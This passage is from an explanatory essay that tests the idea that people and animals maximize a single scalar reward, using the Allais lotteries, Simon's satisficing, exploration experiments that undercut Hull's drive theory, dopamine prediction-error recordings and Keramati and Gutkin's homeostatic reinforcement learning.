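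They acknowledge that they don't know how to write a program for "I want to do well in school", and suggest using a distribution over several programs. Suppose a student thinks there is a 60 percent chance that doing well means good grades and a 40 percent chance that it means understanding the material. If a term scores 8 for grades and 3 for understanding, its expected score is 6. This gives a single number, but the student still has to choose the percentages and decide how to put grades and understanding on the same scale.

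The study also doesn't test whether people maximize the scores they invent. For example, a child who builds a tower for points may stop to admire it or change the rules when she starts to lose.

### The Allais choices

Some choices conflict with every possible utility function. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. We can picture it as lotteries decided by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets.

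| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| B | Nothing | €5 million | €1 million |
| C | €1 million | €1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | €5 million | Nothing |

Option A gives €1 million for certain. Option B gives a 10 percent chance of €5 million, an 89 percent chance of €1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many people prefer A. In a second choice, option C gives an 11 percent chance of €1 million and option D gives a 10 percent chance of €5 million. Many of the same people prefer D.

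Let $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the utilities of nothing, €1 million and €5 million. If a person who maximizes expected utility prefers A to B, then

$$u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.89\,u_1 + 0.01\,u_0, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0.$$

If the same person prefers D to C, then

$$0.10\,u_5 + 0.90\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1 + 0.89\,u_0, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1.$$

The two conclusions contradict each other, whatever the three utilities are. Treating the person's reward as satisfaction instead of money doesn't remove the contradiction, because the argument allows any amount of satisfaction for each prize. The table shows where the contradiction comes from. Tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize in A as in B, and the same prize in C as in D, so by the independence axiom they shouldn't affect either choice. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical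 to the choice between C and D.

As with the flatmates' coin, we can keep the utility by describing the outcomes in more detail. A person who draws ticket 1 after choosing B wins nothing and knows that she gave up a guaranteed million. After choosing D, she also wins nothing, but would probably have won nothing anyway. If the regret in the first case is bad enough, winning nothing has a different utility in each case and the contradiction disappears. This explanation is informative only if we can measure regret in some other way, for instance by checking whether people choose B more often when they will never learn which ticket they drew.

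Another reply is that an agent's behaviour may not match its goal. A chess player who blunders still wants to win, and someone who picks A and D may be making a mistake about what she wants. The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended the axioms, admitted that he had made the common choices himself. After setting out the lotteries by ticket number, he decided that his preference for D over C had been an error. Allais thought that the common choices were reasonable and the axiom was wrong.

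This reply preserves the claim that people's goals have a matching reward, at the expense of part of the descriptive reading, which is about what people do. It also weakens any favourable evidence from behaviour. If choices that conflict with a reward don't show what people want, neither do choices that agree with it, unless we have some independent way to recognize mistakes. Savage's way to recognize them was to think again about the choice, which won't satisfy anyone who shares Sutton's distrust of people's explanations of their own behaviour.

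Experimenters also can't be sure what their subjects are trying to do. Amir and colleagues note that a subject may represent a task differently from the experimenter, or may have preferences other than those implied by the experimenter's reward. For example, a volunteer who earns ten cents for every correct answer may care more about finishing early. Her poor score then shows that she isn't maximizing her earnings, but she may be maximizing something else.

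People may also not be maximizing at all. Hamidi and Deacon quote the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1956 that organisms "satisfice", meaning that they do well enough rather than optimize. A woman looking for a flat might take the first one that is affordable and near her work. A defender of the descriptive reading can reply that viewing more flats takes time, so stopping early may bring the greatest total reward. We could test this by having a friend view the flats for her, so that searching takes none of her time. If she is maximizing, she should then want to hear about more flats before she decides, so if she still takes the first acceptable one, Simon's description fits her better.

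### Rats that explore and monkeys that look out of windows

An older descriptive theory, from the psychologist Clark Hull, was much more specific about what the reward is. It held that all behaviour comes from bodily needs, such as hunger and thirst, or from things an animal has learned to associate with satisfying them. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review the evidence that led most psychologists to reject this view. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and they cross electrified grids to reach new ones. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

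Hull's theory could explain this if the animals had learned that exploring leads to food. But an animal loses interest in a learned reward when it stops leading to the original reward, and exploration keeps its appeal even when it doesn't lead to food. Children also begin to explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn the connection.

These findings refute the claim that animals pursue only the satisfaction of bodily needs. They don't refute the wider claim that animals maximize a scalar reward, since evolution may have made exploration rewarding in itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues take this view. It fits the thirst result, in which an agent did better when rewarded for something that contributed to fitness only indirectly. The wider claim can still be tested, because it predicts that exploring will stay appealing even when it never leads to food. However,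 Singh, Lewis and colleagues don't offer their framework as a theory of how animals learn, and they say explicitly that computational reinforcement learning isn't one, despite what it has borrowed from biology.

### Dopamine and the size of a surprise

The strongest biological support for the descriptive reading comes from dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to send signals. Many reinforcement learning programs learn from a prediction error,

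$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $V(s)$ is the value that the agent expected in its previous state and $V(s')$ is the value it expects in the new one. The error is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

In experiments from the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and other neuroscientists recorded dopamine cells in monkeys that received juice. At first, the cells fired when the juice arrived. After the monkeys had learned that a light predicted the juice, the cells fired at the light and barely responded to the juice. If the juice then didn't arrive, the cells fired below their normal rate at the moment it was due. The formula gives the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discount. The light raises the expected value from 0 to 1, so the error is 1. The juice brings 1 when the monkey expected 1, so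 the error is 0. If no juice comes, the error is −1.

This was a success for reinforcement learning, because computer scientists had devised the formula for programs. But the finding shows only that the brain computes something like the error from which a program learns. As with a trained agent, it doesn't follow that an animal aims at reward, or that all its goals depend on this signal.

Later recordings complicated the picture. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, reports that Ben Engelhard brought Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton, puzzling recordings of dopamine neurons from mice that had performed a complex decision-making task. Daw first advised him to fit them to the usual model, which treats the error as a single number for the whole brain. But individual dopamine neurons respond to different things.

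One explanation is that different neurons compute errors from different parts of what the animal perceives. Suppose a mouse running down a corridor sees a sign that raises its expectation of reward by 2, and at the same moment slows down, which lowers its expectation by 1. A neuron that uses only vision registers an error of 2, and one that uses only movement registers −1. Together they can still add up to the single error of 1 in the usual formula. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) reports dopamine signals that respond to particular visual features, as this model predicts. The finding doesn't establish the model, since the paper also considers that these responses may come from a different pathway.

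If the model is right, variety among the neurons is no evidence against a scalar reward, because the brain may divide up its predictions while still predicting one quantity. The result in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is harder to reconcile with a scalar reward. The researchers recorded dopamine neurons in rats that had learned to expect a particular reward, then changed either the number of drops or the flavour. The neurons fired more when extra drops arrived, as the theory predicts, but also when the flavour changed. If the two flavours are equally good, a pure reward prediction error should be zero when only the flavour changes.

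Dopamine therefore seems to carry information about what arrived as well as how good it was. A rat could still maximize a scalar reward, because it needs to know which reward to expect in order to plan, and it can combine that knowledge with a single measure of value. But we can't treat dopamine as a direct reading of that measure. The evidence is also mixed. The review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) contrasts dopamine activity related to movement, which varies greatly, with the response to reward prediction errors, which is much the same across neurons. According to the review, it is unclear how the varied responses could arise from the uniform one.

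### Hunger and thirst in one formula

Animals also have several needs, and the brain tracks them separately. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (2022) found that some dopamine neurons in mice respond to changes in the body's water level tens of minutes after a thirsty mouse drinks, while others respond to nutrients in the gut. The mice also learned to prefer one fluid to another purely because it rehydrated them better. When the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons after the mice had drunk, the mice didn't learn this preference, so the delayed signals appear to affect what the animals learn to want.

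Hamidi and Deacon use evidence of this kind to challenge the assumption that reward in the brain is scalar. They cite work on several independent pathways that carry information about the body's state to the dopamine system. They also cite work in which artificial agents with competing "selves" did better than agents with one reward in a complex, changing environment. The result about artificial agents concerns how best to build an agent, as does Vamplew and colleagues' argument for separate scores. The result about pathways fits both scalar and non-scalar reward, since we should also expect separate inputs if the brain later combines them into one number.

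As Hamidi and Deacon concede, a fixed formula can combine several drives. They cite a theory that Keramati and Gutkin set out in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). The theory assigns a single number, the drive $D(H)$, to the animal's whole internal state $H$. The drive is larger when the body is further from the state it needs. The reward for eating or drinking something is the amount by which the animal expects it to reduce the drive:

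$$r = D(H) - D(H + K),$$

where $K$ is the animal's estimate of how the food or drink will change its body.

Suppose the drive is the square of the shortage of water plus the square of the shortage of food. A rat that lacks three units of water and one unit of food has a drive of 9 + 1 = 10. Drinking one unit of water reduces the drive to 4 + 1 = 5, so it earns a reward of 10 − 5 = 5. Eating one unit of food instead reduces the drive to 9 + 0 = 9, which earns only 1. Once the rat has drunk all three units, food still earns 1, but another unit of water would take its body past the right level and earn −1. The reward for the same drink therefore depends on the state of the rat's body, even though the formula stays fixed.

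Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal estimates $K$ from taste and smell, before digesting anything. This would explain why dopamine neurons respond immediately to unexpected food, and why food that goes straight into the bloodstream isn't rewarding even though it reduces the drive just as much. But taste alone didn't determine what the mice that learned from rehydration preferred, which complicates this part of the theory. An animal might start with an estimate based on taste and correct it when the water reaches its blood.

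Although one number could combine the drives, animals may not use such a number. To test whether they do, an experimenter could fit a formula to a rat's choices between food and water at some levels of hunger and thirst, then use it to predict the rat's choices at other levels. The descriptive reading would have strong support if the same formula still predicted the rat's choices when she added salt, warmth and a mate to the options. Needing a new formula for every pair of options would be evidence against that reading.
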